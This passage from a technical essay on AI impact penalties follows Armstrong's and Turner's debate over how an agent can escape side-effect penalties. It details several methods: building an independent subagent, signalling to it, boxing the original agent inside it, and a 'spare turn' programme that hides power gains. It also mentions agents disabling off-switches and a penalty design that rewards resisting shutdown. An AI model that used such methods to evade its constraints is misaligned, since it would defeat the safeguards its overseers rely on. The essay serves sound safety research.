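If A instead builds a driver S just after a bend, it incurs a single penalty of 0.59, for the difference between a car that never crashes and one that crashes in five turns. From then on A does nothing, which incurs no penalty, and S steers.

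Discounting narrows this gap. If A discounts its penalties by the same 0.9 per turn, the twenty penalties also add up to about 0.59, so building S doesn't reduce the total. The totals match only because every turn changes V in the same direction. If the road brings an auxiliary goal nearer at one bend and takes it farther away at the next, A is penalized for each change when it drives, but only for the net change when it builds S. Leaving aside the penalty for assembly, building a subagent to drive the same route never incurs a larger penalty than driving it directly, and will often incur a smaller one. Penalizing only losses would avoid much of the problem, because steering mostly preserves what the agent can do.

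Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, illustrate the same weakness with a jumping agent. In an inaction rollout the agent can take off but can't control its landing, so a safe jump looks like a fall. They recommend developing other rollout policies, such as the agent's current policy. Krakovna and colleagues had suggested a better default action for the car, such as following the road. How well either idea works against S depends on a question that Armstrong first answered wrongly.

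### The signal that was supposed to free S

On 18 February 2020, in *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong argued that S could escape almost all restrictions even with rollouts. He allowed the imagined agent in the rollout to follow any fixed policy, π₀, which is usually to do nothing. The penalty for building S depends on what would happen if A followed π₀ for some number of turns and then pursued an auxiliary goal as well as it could. The real A won't do that, so it can give S a conditional programme much like the one it uses without rollouts. S keeps the measured values at their baseline while A behaves like the imagined agent, and can do as it likes once A shows that it is doing something else.

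When π₀ is inaction, A wants to do nothing after building S, because that keeps its later penalties at zero. But the imagined agent also does nothing, so S can't tell the two apart. Armstrong's answer was that A would signal to S that it was not following π₀, perhaps by attaching a message to its idle action or by making a very small movement for a tiny penalty.

A commenter doubted that S could do anything while keeping every auxiliary value at its baseline, for every goal and every moment at which A might switch to that goal. Armstrong replied that this depends on how soon S learns what A is doing. If S had to wait until A took up a goal, S would need enough power to control many goals at once. He wrote that with an early signal, S would be "(almost) completely unconstrained".

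He used the trick again on 24 February in the first version of *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, with A spinning on the spot as the signal. A commenter called Gurkenglas noticed that the spin would incur a penalty, because it is an action and has its own pair of rollouts. If A spins and then waits, S can move freely. If A only waits, S stays restrained. Everything S does with its freedom is a difference between these two futures, so A is penalized for it on the turn it gives the signal.

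For example, suppose S will smash the vase two turns after A gives the signal that frees S. Building S incurs no penalty, because in both futures the imagined A never gives the signal and the vase stays whole. But giving the signal incurs a penalty of 0.81, the same as putting the vase on the belt. A message attached to an idle action incurs the same penalty if S responds to it, however little the message itself changes in the world.

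Armstrong corrected the post, although *(In)action rollouts* still contains the earlier claim. When the rollout policy is inaction, the trick fails, because the real A and the imagined one behave identically and any signal that could distinguish them incurs a penalty as large as the freedom it gives S.

The trick still works when the rollouts use a different policy from the one-turn comparison. Suppose a designer worried about winding roads makes the imagined agent follow the road in the rollouts, but still compares each action with doing nothing for one turn. A builds S and then does nothing. Doing nothing incurs no penalty, and it shows S that A is not following the road, so S can act without restriction. Building S incurred no penalty either, because in both rollouts A kept following the road and S kept its promise. Armstrong concluded that a designer should use the same policy for both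 purposes.

The trick also fails if the rollouts use A's real policy, as Lindner and colleagues suggest. A's policy after building S is to do nothing, so the rollout is an inaction rollout again. This requires A to stay idle throughout the other future, in which it doesn't build S, as in their proposal. If the designer used A's real policy there too, A would idle for one turn and build S on the next, so the penalty would only measure the difference between building S now and building it one turn later. For an S that smashes the vase two turns after A builds it, the penalty would be 0.08 instead of 0.81.

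### One payment for everything S does

With the corrected rollouts, A is penalized for S when it builds S. The penalty compares two predicted futures in which A stays idle, one with S at work and one without S. Since A does stay idle, the first prediction is accurate, and the penalty includes every later effect that S has on A's measured abilities.

The stepwise baseline has in effect become an inaction baseline that starts when A builds S. Gurkenglas objected that the two are different, because a stepwise baseline always branches off at the last step. Armstrong answered that they are the same here, since A does nothing after building S and so incurs the whole penalty at once instead of turn by turn.

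Rollouts therefore close the gap that *Appendix* first exposed, in which S could do anything once it existed. They don't restore the restrictions that applied to A. In the teleporter world, S can no longer press the red button, but it can still gain the power to teleport.

Because A receives the whole penalty at once, it also has no reason to limit the damage afterwards. Krakovna's *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives a simple example. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. As Lindner and colleagues explain, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes the door. Closing the door can even add to the penalty, because an open door is now the default. Similarly, if S turned out to be more destructive than A had predicted, switching it off would be a change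 from the default, and A might be penalized for that too.

Krakovna gave this as the reason for abandoning the stepwise baseline. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Krakovna preferred something closer to the inaction baseline, fixed at the start. The agent would then have a reason to close the door. To stop it from also undoing its task, the designer would reward every state in which the task remains done, so an agent that saved a vase would keep earning reward only while the vase stayed whole. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a new reason to resist shutdown, since it keeps collecting rewards after it finishes the task. Krakovna called the choice of baseline an open problem.

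## Gaining power and losing power under a fixed baseline

Once S exists, the corrected rollouts amount to an inaction baseline, under which A can't bring the penalty to zero just by standing still. How much a subagent can still help A depends on whether the penalty counts gains in ability, losses, or both. A penalty on losses still constrains A and S together, while a penalty on gains mostly stops working. Armstrong remarked that the opposite result would have better suited the spirit of low impact.

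### Two corridors

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* works through these cases in the grid world where S stood still for its first two turns. R0 gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button, and the auxiliary reward R does the same for the red button. A starts eight moves from the red button, so with γ = 0.9 its attainable utility V_R is 0.9^8, or 0.430. Only robots change anything in this world, so the inaction baseline is always the starting state, where V_R is 0.430. Armstrong first considers a penalty on gains alone, under which A loses ω · max(0, V_R − 0.430) each turn, where ω is the weight of the penalty.

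A short corridor leads to the blue button in about nine turns, but it passes right beside the red button. Each of the first seven steps brings A closer to the red button and raises V_R, up to 0.9 on the nearest square. The discounted penalties for these steps add up to about 0.99 (before multiplying by ω), while the blue button is worth only 0.9^9, or 0.387. The other route takes 28 turns and never comes within eight moves of the red button. This is possible because a one-way door just west of the blue button stops a robot there from walking back west towards the red one. If ω is above about a third, A takes the long route and earns 0.9^28, or 0.052.

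S can take the short corridor, which needs nine turns, so building S is worthwhile if the assembly takes fewer than 19. With a five-turn assembly, S presses the blue button on turn 14. That is worth 0.229, more than four times what A gets by walking.

S passes as close to the red button as A would have. From the square above it, S could press the button in one move, so a formula that measured S's ability would give 0.9. But V_R measures what A would get if A switched to pursuing R. A is still at its starting square, and S follows its own programme and won't help, so the best A could do is walk eight moves to the button. V_R is therefore still 0.430, and the penalty is zero.

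Building S is even more attractive without the one-way door. The last squares of the long route are then fewer than eight moves from the red button, so A incurs penalties as it approaches the blue one. Suppose the two buttons are three squares apart. On the last five steps V_R rises from 0.478 to 0.729, and the discounted penalties come to about 0.050, almost the whole value of the blue button. A would then incur more penalties walking away. With ω = 1, an agent that couldn't build anything would therefore stay at home. An agent that can build S still gets 0.229 with no penalty, so building S is better than every other way of pressing the blue button, and would be even if assembling it incurred a modest penalty.

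### Why S must not take orders

The obvious repair is to add S's own ability to the penalty, since S could step onto the red button and A could have programmed it to. Armstrong objects that the designer would have to define in advance what counts as a subagent, and would also have to say what S "could" do, which may have no clear meaning. Instead of building something that chooses between options, A could roll a boulder down the short corridor so that it lands on the blue button. We can't sensibly ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south at the red button, because its momentum determines its path. Armstrong asks how this differs from a robot whose programme determines its path.

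A escapes the penalty only if S does not obey A. If S were beside the red button and would obey when A shouted "go south!", shouting would be A's best policy for R. V_R would be 0.9, and A would incur the same penalty as if it were standing there itself. An obedient S would therefore have to take the long corridor too. In their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) state the same condition, that A must not control S once S begins to act, because otherwise S's actions count as A's.

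The penalty therefore gives A a reason to make S independent. An agent with this objective does best with a helper it can't redirect if something goes wrong, which a designer concerned about side effects is unlikely to want.

### What S still may not do

Even though A can't give S orders, the penalty still limits what S can do. Suppose the red button lies in the short corridor, so that any robot using the corridor has to step on it. As S approaches, A's best policy for R is to stand still and wait for S to press the button. V_R rises from 0.478, when S is seven squares away, to 1 when S arrives. The discounted penalties add up to about 1.24, far more than the blue button is worth.

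S can still take the long route. The route passes close to the red button near the end, but V_R doesn't change because S will never press it. With the same distances as before and no one-way door, S presses the blue button on turn 33, which is worth 0.031. This is small, but A would incur a penalty for making the same journey.

The auxiliary reward limits only what S actually brings about. Armstrong illustrates this with a slightly different reward R′, given only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. S can now go straight through the short corridor as long as it spends two turns on the button. That takes one turn longer than walking through, so S reaches the blue button on turn 15, which is worth 0.206. A can't do the same, even though its actual effect on R′ would also be zero. V_R′ measures what A could collect if it wanted R′, and an agent that wanted R′ would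 step off after one turn. A therefore incurs a penalty for approaching the button, whatever it plans to do there.

Under the penalty, A must not become more able to raise the auxiliary reward, whereas S must only avoid raising it. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong wrote, "Roughly, attainable utility becomes twenty billion questions." The penalty is a little weaker than this comparison suggests, because Armstrong and Levinstein chose the variables in their twenty billion questions approach to register any attempt to expand, and nobody chooses AUP's auxiliary rewards for that purpose. Armstrong expects that S could become very powerful without noticeably raising any of these rewards, and then take control of them all.

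### When the penalty counts only losses

To study a penalty on losses, the kind that relative reachability uses, Armstrong moves the red button to the long corridor, 15 moves from A, so V_R starts at 0.9^15, or 0.206. A incurs a penalty whenever it is more than 15 moves from the button. At 20 moves, V_R is 0.122 and the penalty is 0.084. A stays within 15 moves of the button in the long corridor but not in the short one.

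A can again build S and send it down the short corridor. This differs from the earlier escape because A is still at home, 15 moves from the red button, with its abilities intact.

The difference appears if S comes without legs and A has to give up its own. A then can't reach the red button, so V_R depends entirely on what S will do. If S ignores A and never goes to the red button, V_R falls to 0 and A incurs a penalty of 0.206 on every turn from then on, about 2 in total after discounting.

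Suppose instead that S goes to the red button within 15 turns. V_R doesn't fall at first, because A only has to wait for S to arrive. But R gives its reward only once, so after S presses the button V_R is 0, while the baseline value is still 0.206. S can waste only one turn on the way, so it has no time to visit the blue button first. With ω = 1, the penalties after S presses the red button come to at least twice the value of the blue button by the time S reaches it. If S sets out for the red button too late, there is some penalty both before and after it presses the button. An independent S therefore always leads to a penalty here, and a designer can set ω high enough for the penalty to outweigh the reward.

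If S will go to the red button whenever A orders it to, A keeps its ability to get that button pressed, as long as S stays close enough to arrive within 15 turns. A can then order S past the red button to the blue one without penalty. A penalty on losses therefore encourages A to keep control of S, which a penalty on gains encourages A to give up.

### When the penalty counts both

AUP's absolute-value penalty is the sum of the two one-sided penalties. In the first grid world, where A starts eight moves from the red button, A alone can avoid the penalty only on squares exactly eight moves from the button. With a subagent S, A has to ensure that S does not actually raise R above its baseline value and that A and S together can always raise R to that value.

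Armstrong compares this to a reward for the amount of cash in a person's pocket. The person can keep the amount low by spending the cash, while holding a bank card that lets them withdraw more at any time.

S therefore has to obey A to some extent. Suppose A gives S the only pair of legs. S must stay within eight squares of the red button and, if A asks, reach it exactly eight turns later. If S is three squares away when A asks, it waits five turns before walking. V_R then stays at 0.430, and A never asks.

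Staying within eight squares restricts a slow robot, but the restriction weakens as S becomes more powerful, which is a bad property for a penalty designed to limit power. An S that could teleport, for example, could keep its promise from anywhere by waiting seven turns and then jumping.

### The general result

The grid worlds are examples of a general result that Armstrong proved in February 2020. The proof uses the general form from Krakovna and colleagues, a weighted sum of f(V_k(s) − V_k(s′)) over the measured quantities k, and assumes the inaction baseline. Under this baseline, neither A nor S can affect V_k(s′), so the proof can treat it as a constant.

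Let v_k(s, π_A, π_S) be the amount of quantity k that results when A follows policy π_A from state s and S follows π_S. For AUP, this is the expected discounted auxiliary reward. A has programmed S to react to what A does, and σ(π_A) is the policy S follows when A follows π_A. Armstrong defines the excess power of A as the most it could achieve for k, given how S would react, minus the baseline value:

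P_k(A) = max over π_A of v_k(s, π_A, σ(π_A)) − V_k(s′)

The excess power of the pair is what A and S could achieve if both of them wanted k:

P_k(A,S) = max over π_A and π_S of v_k(s, π_A, π_S) − V_k(s′)

The second maximum covers every combination that the first does, because S can follow any policy instead of only σ(π_A). Therefore P_k(A,S) ≥ P_k(A).

D(A) is the actual penalty, the weighted sum of f(P_k(A)), and D(A,S) is the same sum with the excess power of the pair A and S. A designer would like to limit D(A,S), but can't write it into the objective without defining what a subagent is. The question is therefore whether a low D(A) guarantees a low D(A,S).

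For a penalty on losses, it does. The function f(x) = max(−x, 0) never increases as x increases, so the larger excess power of the pair gives an equal or smaller penalty for every k. Adding up over k gives

D(A,S) ≤ D(A)

If A has kept its abilities, then A and S together have kept them too. The penalty on A can be stricter than necessary. When A gives its legs to an S that ignores A and never goes near the red button, D(A) is 0.206. But S could reach the button in 14 turns, so the pair has lost nothing and D(A,S) is zero.

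For a penalty on gains, f(x) = max(x, 0) never decreases as x increases, so the inequality is reversed. D(A) can be zero while D(A,S) is large. For example, when S is beside the red button in the short corridor, A's excess power is 0 and the pair's is 0.9 − 0.430 = 0.470.

A weaker guarantee remains. Let π_A now be the policy that A actually follows. It can't do better for k than A's best policy for k, so

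v_k(s, π_A, σ(π_A)) − V_k(s′) ≤ P_k(A)

The left side is how far A and S will actually raise quantity k above the baseline. If d(A) is the penalty calculated from these actual amounts, then d(A) ≤ D(A), so a low penalty on A limits what A and S do, but not what they could do.

When f is the absolute value, both results apply, so the penalty on A limits the pair's losses of ability and its actual gains, but the pair can still acquire any amount of unused power. The proof depends only on the direction of f, not on corridors or buttons, or on whether V_k measures reachability or reward.

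### How much the guarantee on losses protects

Relative reachability is vulnerable to subagents despite the inequality D(A,S) ≤ D(A), because the inequality concerns what A and S could do together, while a penalty on losses is meant to prevent damage. A powerful S can do damage that A could still have undone. Suppose S breaks a vase but could make an identical one in a single turn, and would do so if A asked. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reachability of the state with the whole vase falls only from 1 to 0.9, whereas it would fall to 0 if nobody could replace the vase. Without discounting, it doesn't fall at all. S can therefore break many vases almost without penalty, provided it could replace them all quickly. If A never asks, the vases stay broken. The penalty measures only what A could bring about, so S doesn't have to replace them when their owner asks.

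Naiff and Goel make the general point that subagents don't directly break reachability measures, because a subagent S that hinders the agent A still leads to a penalty. But they add that subagents let A gain power, and a powerful agent has so many actions available that it can have a large impact and still keep its ability to reach its goals.

This is a sound criticism of relative reachability, but it isn't specific to subagents. A penalty on losses doesn't stop A from gaining power, and the loss-only agents in earlier experiments disabled their off-switch without a subagent. If A learned to make vases, it could also break them without penalty. S matters here because it may be the easiest way for A to become that powerful.

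Some protection remains even against a powerful S. The formula measures reachability from the current state, after the damage, so S can't avoid the penalty by programming itself to have behaved differently if A had asked earlier. If S burns the only copy of a manuscript and nobody could reconstruct it, every state containing the manuscript becomes unreachable and counts toward the penalty. A penalty on losses therefore still discourages damage that A and S couldn't repair, though they can repair more as they become more capable.

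### Which designs survive

*Subagents and impact measures* summarises the results in two tables. The first asks whether S neutralises the penalty, given that A has managed to build it:

| Impact penalty | Neutralised under the stepwise inaction baseline? | Neutralised under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-indexical | Yes | No |
| Indexical, penalizes losses | Yes | No |
| Indexical, penalizes gains | Yes | Mostly |

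Every design fails under the plain stepwise baseline, because A can simply do nothing. The last column applies only when the baseline is fixed. The stepwise version of relative reachability that Krakovna and colleagues adopted matches the last column only because it includes rollouts.

The entry for penalties on gains is "Mostly" because S may not actually raise the auxiliary rewards. The second table covers three specific designs under the inaction baseline, and also asks whether A could build S in the first place:

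| Design | Can A build S? | Does S neutralise the penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility preservation | Probably | Mostly |

Twenty billion questions allows A to build S because it penalizes changes in the world, and a robot inside the AI's own box needn't change any of the variables. S then gives A no advantage, because the penalty is non-indexical. Armstrong adds the qualification that A might want to build S far away, outside the region the variables cover. But A would have the same reason to go there itself, so the problem is the choice of variables.

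Relative reachability also allows A to build S, provided its states leave out details about A and any subagents. Otherwise, building a robot could make every state without that robot harder to reach. Of the three, only AUP makes building S difficult, because a new helper usually changes what A can achieve. Once built, S escapes most of the penalty.

The tables separate the effect of the baseline from the effect of the measure, as Krakovna had suggested in a comment on one of Armstrong's earlier posts. Krakovna suspected that twenty billion questions would fail under the stepwise baseline, which it does, and expected attainable utility to avoid the problem under the inaction baseline, as relative reachability does. The general result shows that attainable utility avoids it for losses of power but not for gains.

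Armstrong thinks the results undermine the spirit of AUP much more than that of relative reachability. S removes most of the limit AUP was meant to place on power, but it doesn't defeat relative reachability's aim of keeping many states within reach. According to a comment under the summary tables, both penalties have the same problem with excess power, but AUP is meant to keep power low and relative reachability to keep it high, so the problem matters in practice only for AUP.

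One possible repair for AUP, raised in the same comment, is to replace its auxiliary rewards with one reward for each state of the world, as relative reachability does. Armstrong's result implies that this wouldn't limit the pair's power, because the penalty would still count gains in the same way. It would limit what S does much more tightly, though, since S couldn't bring about any state sooner than A could have reached it from the baseline. However, according to the comment, a real agent can't observe the whole state of the world, so the penalty would limit only changes in the agent's beliefs about what it can reach.

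### A inside S

The partly obedient S suggests a general method for escaping a penalty on both gains and losses. A first helps S to become powerful. S then disables A, with A's cooperation, until A can do only two things: stay idle, or ask S to increase some quantity k. A has programmed S to meet two conditions:

1. While A stays idle, S never raises any quantity k above its baseline value.
2. If A asks for k, S can raise it at least to the baseline value.

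The first condition ensures that A couldn't do better by staying idle and letting S carry on. The second preserves A's measured ability, because A could always ask S for help. S must also avoid giving A more than the baseline amount, or the penalty would count a gain. If S can give more, it can usually give exactly that amount by delaying its help, as in the corridor. A then stays idle forever and the penalty is zero, however powerful S becomes.

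S must become strong enough to meet any request that A could have met by itself before it disables A, or the lost ability would incur a penalty. The conditions must also hold for every auxiliary reward and on every later turn. The illustrated summary concedes that this is a lot to satisfy when there are many rewards, but notes that S is intelligent and can satisfy many conditions at once. In a world that changes by itself, the baseline values change too, and S would have to keep matching them. *Appendix* notes that this could make a suitable S either harder or easier to build.

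In the extreme case, S builds a box around A and carries it inside. A never says anything, and the circumstances in which S would obey its orders never arise. The box preserves A's measured ability, so the original penalty D stays low. S only has to respect the weaker penalty d, which limits its actual effects on the auxiliary rewards but lets it accumulate power. Armstrong calls this the ultimate subagent and describes it as simply A with fewer restrictions.

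## Turner's repairs: checking intent and penalising the agent's own goal

Turner tried twice to stop an agent from gaming the penalty. In 2018 Turner proposed testing whether each action served the task. In February 2020, after Armstrong's posts appeared, Turner dropped the auxiliary rewards and penalised A for becoming better able to earn its own reward.

### Testing what an action is for

Turner at first expected AUP to handle subagents without a special rule, reasoning that creating a powerful successor changes what A can achieve about as much as becoming one. *Towards a New Impact Measure* still lists several ways to cheat the penalty. An agent could delay an effect until after the period the penalty covers, or take early steps that mute people's reaction to a later one. It could also build a device that detects which goal it is pursuing. When the agent took up an auxiliary goal, the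 device would show it observations that kept its attainable utility unchanged. The rest of the time, the agent could pursue its task freely. Turner credited this idea to Daniel Demski. It is an early form of the conditional programme that Armstrong later gave to S.

Turner's remedy was intent verification. An agent working towards a goal should take only actions that make the goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Any other action is probably meant to manipulate the penalty. For each action, intent verification compares the best task score the agent could still reach after acting with the best it could reach after idling. If acting doesn't give a strictly higher score, the action incurs an extra penalty of 1.01. Task scores in the 2018 version ran from 0 to 1, so this penalty outweighed any possible score and the agent would never choose such an action.

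This works only if actions are small. If a single action is "go to the store and buy food", an agent can hide an evasive step inside a useful action. For that case Turner suggested letting the agent choose only between ∅ and whatever action an unpenalised agent would take. The agent would then follow the unrestricted best plan until the impact became too large, and stop there.

Armstrong had meanwhile described a subagent designed to get around the 2018 penalty. That version used every computable goal as an auxiliary goal, gave simpler goals more weight, and defined each goal over histories of actions and observations instead of states of the world. Suppose A's first action can be either "null", which does nothing, or "sub", which creates S. S then works on the task while keeping A's later observations exactly as they would have been without S.

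Any auxiliary goal that gives points for choosing null and then seeing a red light has a twin that gives the same points for choosing sub and then seeing a red light. The twin is about equally simple, so it has about the same weight. Swapping null and sub throughout turns the penalty for one into the penalty for the other. Creating the subagent S, which may transform the world, therefore incurs about the same penalty as doing nothing. Armstrong thought that auxiliary goals about the world itself would fix this, but that the resulting penalty would be almost the same as his twenty billion questions.

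Turner replied that intent verification already ruled the plan out, since building such an S would involve many steps that didn't help the task. Armstrong admitted that he had missed that part of the proposal, but he didn't think it worked. He asked how the test could tell an agent that honestly keeps its effects small from one that unleashes a subagent, when both fall short of the unrestricted best plan. For example, an agent told to make coffee makes less of it if it takes care not to crush a baby on the way. He argued that any such plan, once divided finely enough, contains actions that make the task less attainable.

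Turner answered that some suboptimal actions are still better than doing nothing. Making one paperclip is better than making none, and an agent that crushed the baby might be shut down. Armstrong replied that if crushing the baby leads to shutdown, avoiding it is part of the best plan. He also imagined a paperclip machine that, after the agent has ordered one clip, asks whether it is sure it doesn't want more. Confirming would be honest restraint, but an agent that wants paperclips would do better to order more. Turner said it was an open question how many gentle plans would pass the test.

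Armstrong seems to be right here. If the shortest path to the coffee runs over the baby, a robot on a grid has to step sideways first to avoid the baby. That step brings the robot no closer to the coffee than standing still would, so it incurs the 1.01 penalty.

Another commenter pointed out that the intent check can make the agent delay. Suppose the agent has 20 turns for a plan that takes five, in a world it can predict perfectly. On turn 1 it can reach the full score whether it acts or waits, so acting isn't strictly better and incurs the 1.01 penalty. The agent has to wait until turn 16, when any further delay would make it fail the task. Turner agreed that this would happen in such worlds but did not expect them to be common.

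The test would have caught at least one of Armstrong's 2020 subagents, the one that does nothing on its first two turns, because switching it on delays the task by two turns, while idling for a turn and then building an unrestrained S delays it by only one. But the test also forbids the sideways step, which is a serious drawback, and Turner and colleagues left it out of their 2019 objective, which contains only the task reward and the scaled penalty. The 2018 proposal had also measured impact in units of making one paperclip. The 2019 version keeps a trace of this, since a designer can still divide the penalty by the penalty for some mild action.

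### Replacing the auxiliary reward

The 2018 post also mentioned a special case in which the agent's only auxiliary goal is its own. Turner described this as gaining utility without changing one's ability to gain it, and thought it might work. He published a developed version of the idea on 27 February 2020, three days after Armstrong's illustrated summary.

Penalising the agent's own goal rests on Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture, which says that when an AI has the wrong goal, the best plan for that goal tends to be catastrophic because it involves seeking power. If that is right, an agent with no reason to gain power has little reason to cause a catastrophe. Turner first considered a single auxiliary reward that gives 1 for every turn the agent stays switched on. This seems a good proxy for power, since most kinds of power help an agent to stay on. But a clever agent could defeat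 it as before, by building a machine that holds the agent to its original chance of survival whenever the agent starts to pursue survival.

Turner's fix was to use R0 as the auxiliary reward. In Turner's numbering this is equation 2:

(2) penalty = λ · |Q_R0(s, a) − Q_R0(s, ∅)| / Q_R0(s, ∅)

An agent seeks power to do better at its own goal, so penalising it for doing better at that goal should remove the motive. The measure cannot differ from what it is meant to measure, because they are the same quantity.

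Three corrections followed. Q_R0(s, a) includes the reward the agent earns on the current turn, so equation 2 penalises the agent for doing its task as well as for gaining power. Turner therefore dropped the immediate reward and compared only what the agent could achieve afterwards. Writing Next(a) for the expected value of V_R0 in the state that follows action a, this gives

(3) penalty = λ · |Next(a) − Next(∅)| / Q_R0(s, ∅)

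The agent may now collect as much reward as it likes on a given turn, as long as its prospects of future reward stay the same. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if an agent can safely take whatever reward it can get in a single step.

The denominator was also a problem, because it grows as the agent becomes more powerful and so shrinks the penalty. Turner argued that this is the wrong way round. An agent might raise its attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful and taking basic security precautions, while getting from 0.9 to 0.99 probably means taking power away from people. Equation 4 divides instead by what the agent would lose by idling for one turn:

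(4) penalty = λ · |Next(a) − Next(∅)| / (V_R0(s) − Q_R0(s, ∅))

If idling loses nothing, the denominator is zero and the agent simply has to do nothing.

Finally, Turner stopped penalising decreases. A cautious plan usually lowers what the agent could achieve for R0, compared with the most ruthless plan, and the designer wants cautious plans. So equation 5 is

(5) penalty = λ · max(Next(a) − Next(∅), 0) / (V_R0(s) − Q_R0(s, ∅))

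Suppose A is four moves from its goal, the fourth move earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. V_R0 is 0.9³, or 0.729, and idling for a turn first would reduce it to 0.656, so the denominator is 0.073. After a step forward V_R0 is 0.81, and after an idle turn it is still 0.729, so the numerator is 0.081. The penalty is 1.11λ for each of the first three moves. The fourth move incurs no penalty because the reward arrives at once. The discounted penalties total about 3.01λ, so A sets out only if λ is below 0.24. If the goal were 20 moves away, λ would have to be below 0.014.

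Nothing in this example is dangerous, but every step before the last incurs the full penalty because walking straight to the goal is the best plan available. Turner intended the formula for richer worlds, where the best plan for R0 might be to seize a factory. An agent that bent one paperclip by hand there would barely improve its prospects, so it would incur only a small fraction of the penalty for starting to seize the factory. Turner hoped that the penalty for any catastrophic plan would be at least ten times the penalty for the most drastic reasonable one. A designer who gradually lowered λ would then get a helpful plan before any catastrophic plan became worthwhile for the agent.

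Equation 5 needs no auxiliary rewards and only requires the agent to predict how well it can achieve its main goal. Turner considered the choice of ∅ the only arbitrary part left, and thought even a randomly chosen action would work unless it systematically helped the agent gain ability.

### Why S should have become pointless

Turner's argument that this removed the motive for S depends on an inequality. Let V_AUP(s) be the most that A can expect from state s under its actual objective, the task reward minus the penalty. Then in every state

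V_R0(s) ≥ V_AUP(s)

The penalty can only reduce A's total reward, so the best plan for R0 alone earns at least as much as A's best plan under the penalised objective. If V_R0 stays low, V_AUP must stay low too.

Suppose A builds an S that neutralises the penalty by keeping Q_R0(s, a) close to Q_R0(s, ∅) from then on. With arbitrary auxiliary rewards, the same strategy worked well for A, because S could limit A's ability to pursue those rewards while working hard on R0. When R0 is itself the auxiliary reward, limiting A's ability to pursue it also limits what A can gain, so Turner asked why A would build S at all.

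Turner noted two weaknesses in footnotes. The inequality sets only a ceiling, so V_AUP can still rise as high as V_R0. A might also still want a subagent to smooth out the small fluctuations in V_R0 that incur penalties during harmless plans. Turner thought the incentive to do this, and to commit to permanent inaction as soon as possible, was probably one of the main remaining problems with equation 5.

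### A spare turn

Armstrong replied that A could build S without the measure registering any gain, and Turner printed the reply in an appendix to the same post. Turner's footnote credits this problem to a commenter called Ofer. Once S exists, A can idle and incur no further penalty, as before, but the way A gets S built is new.

Suppose building S takes N turns and is close to the best plan for R0. A first programmes S to restrain A for one turn and then maximise R0 if A finishes building it in N turns, but to maximise R0 immediately if A takes N + 1 turns. At any point during the work, A can continue or pause for a turn with the same expected R0, because S starts maximising R0 after N + 1 turns either way.

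For example, suppose N is 5 and a free S needs three more turns to earn the reward. Discounting multiplies a reward or penalty on turn n by 0.9ⁿ.

 Without the restraint, S would earn it on turn 8, so V_R0 starts at 0.430. An openly built S would incur the full penalty of 1.11λ on each of the five turns, or about 4.10λ after discounting, which is worth it only if λ is below 0.105. With the restraining programme, the reward arrives on turn 9 whether A works or pauses on any given turn:

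| | Reward arrives | Value at the start | Discounted penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| S without restraint | Turn 8 | 0.430 | 4.10λ |
| S with the spare turn | Turn 9 | 0.387 | 0 |

A gives up a tenth of its reward and escapes the whole penalty, whatever the value of λ.

The inequality still holds throughout, since V_AUP is 0.387 at the start and V_R0 is 0.430. But the penalty, which was supposed to keep V_R0 down, lets it rise to 0.656 by the end of turn 5. Five turns of idling would have left it at 0.430. No single comparison shows this rise, because each one covers only what would have happened if A had paused for that one turn, and the programme lets A pause once without losing anything.

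Equations 4 and 5 complicate the trick. If building S is A's best plan and pausing loses nothing, the denominator is zero, and under Turner's rule A must do nothing. A would then use up its spare turn and incur the usual penalty for the rest of the work. But Armstrong assumed only that building S was close to the best plan. If A always has a slightly better plan that it declines, the denominator is positive and the numerator is zero, so the penalty is zero. A can therefore still avoid the penalty, but under narrower conditions than with the auxiliary rewards.

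Turner took the reply to mean that the weak point had moved from the choice of auxiliary reward to exactly how inaction is measured. Earlier objections had all turned out to concern design choices that could be fixed, so Turner expected the same of this one. In a footnote, Turner conceded that the problem had survived every other improvement, which was some evidence that it was harder. Armstrong later added that S was only a clear example of a more general fault, which is that A can restrict its own future actions, and Turner basically agreed.

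### The off-switch test

Turner tried equation 5 in one small grid world, the one with the off-switch from the 2019 experiments. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, if it isn't shut down first. Without rollouts, the original penalty for disabling the switch is tiny, so the only large penalty is for reaching the goal, which ends the episode and any chance of auxiliary reward. That penalty is about λ, so the agent disables the switch and reaches the goal whenever λ is at most 1. Under equation 5, it does so only when λ is at most 0.125. Equation 5 doesn't penalise the move that reaches the goal, but it does penalise the moves leading up to it.

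The agent therefore accepts shutdown over a much wider range of λ, including the 2019 default of 0.67. But the test can't show that it would do anything useful. Turner and colleagues explain that an agent in this world can't both reach the goal and leave the switch alone, so the best possible outcome is an unfinished task. An agent deterred by the penalty from every useful action would also get a perfect result. Turner considered it an open question whether equation 5 encourages the intended moderate plans in richer worlds.

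### Whether own-reward AUP measures power

Krakovna objected strongly in the comments, partly to prevent the impression that the field had adopted this version. Random auxiliary rewards have a decent chance of covering the outcomes people care about. The agent's own reward usually doesn't cover them, and if it did, nobody would need an impact penalty. Krakovna also expected the design to set the task and the penalty against each other, so that, depending on λ, the agent would either do nothing or maximise its reward. This happens in the four-move example, where A either walks straight to the goal or stays put.

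Turner replied that the penalty was meant to protect human goals only indirectly, by keeping the agent from gaining power so that people could still pursue their own goals. Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, explained that the penalty tracks the agent's ability to get what it wants, while the aim is to preserve people's ability to get what they want. Keeping the agent's ability steady protects people's ability only if both depend on how much power the agent has. Shah didn't believe that limiting the agent's ability to achieve its own goal would keep its power low, unless the penalty was so strong that the agent did nothing.

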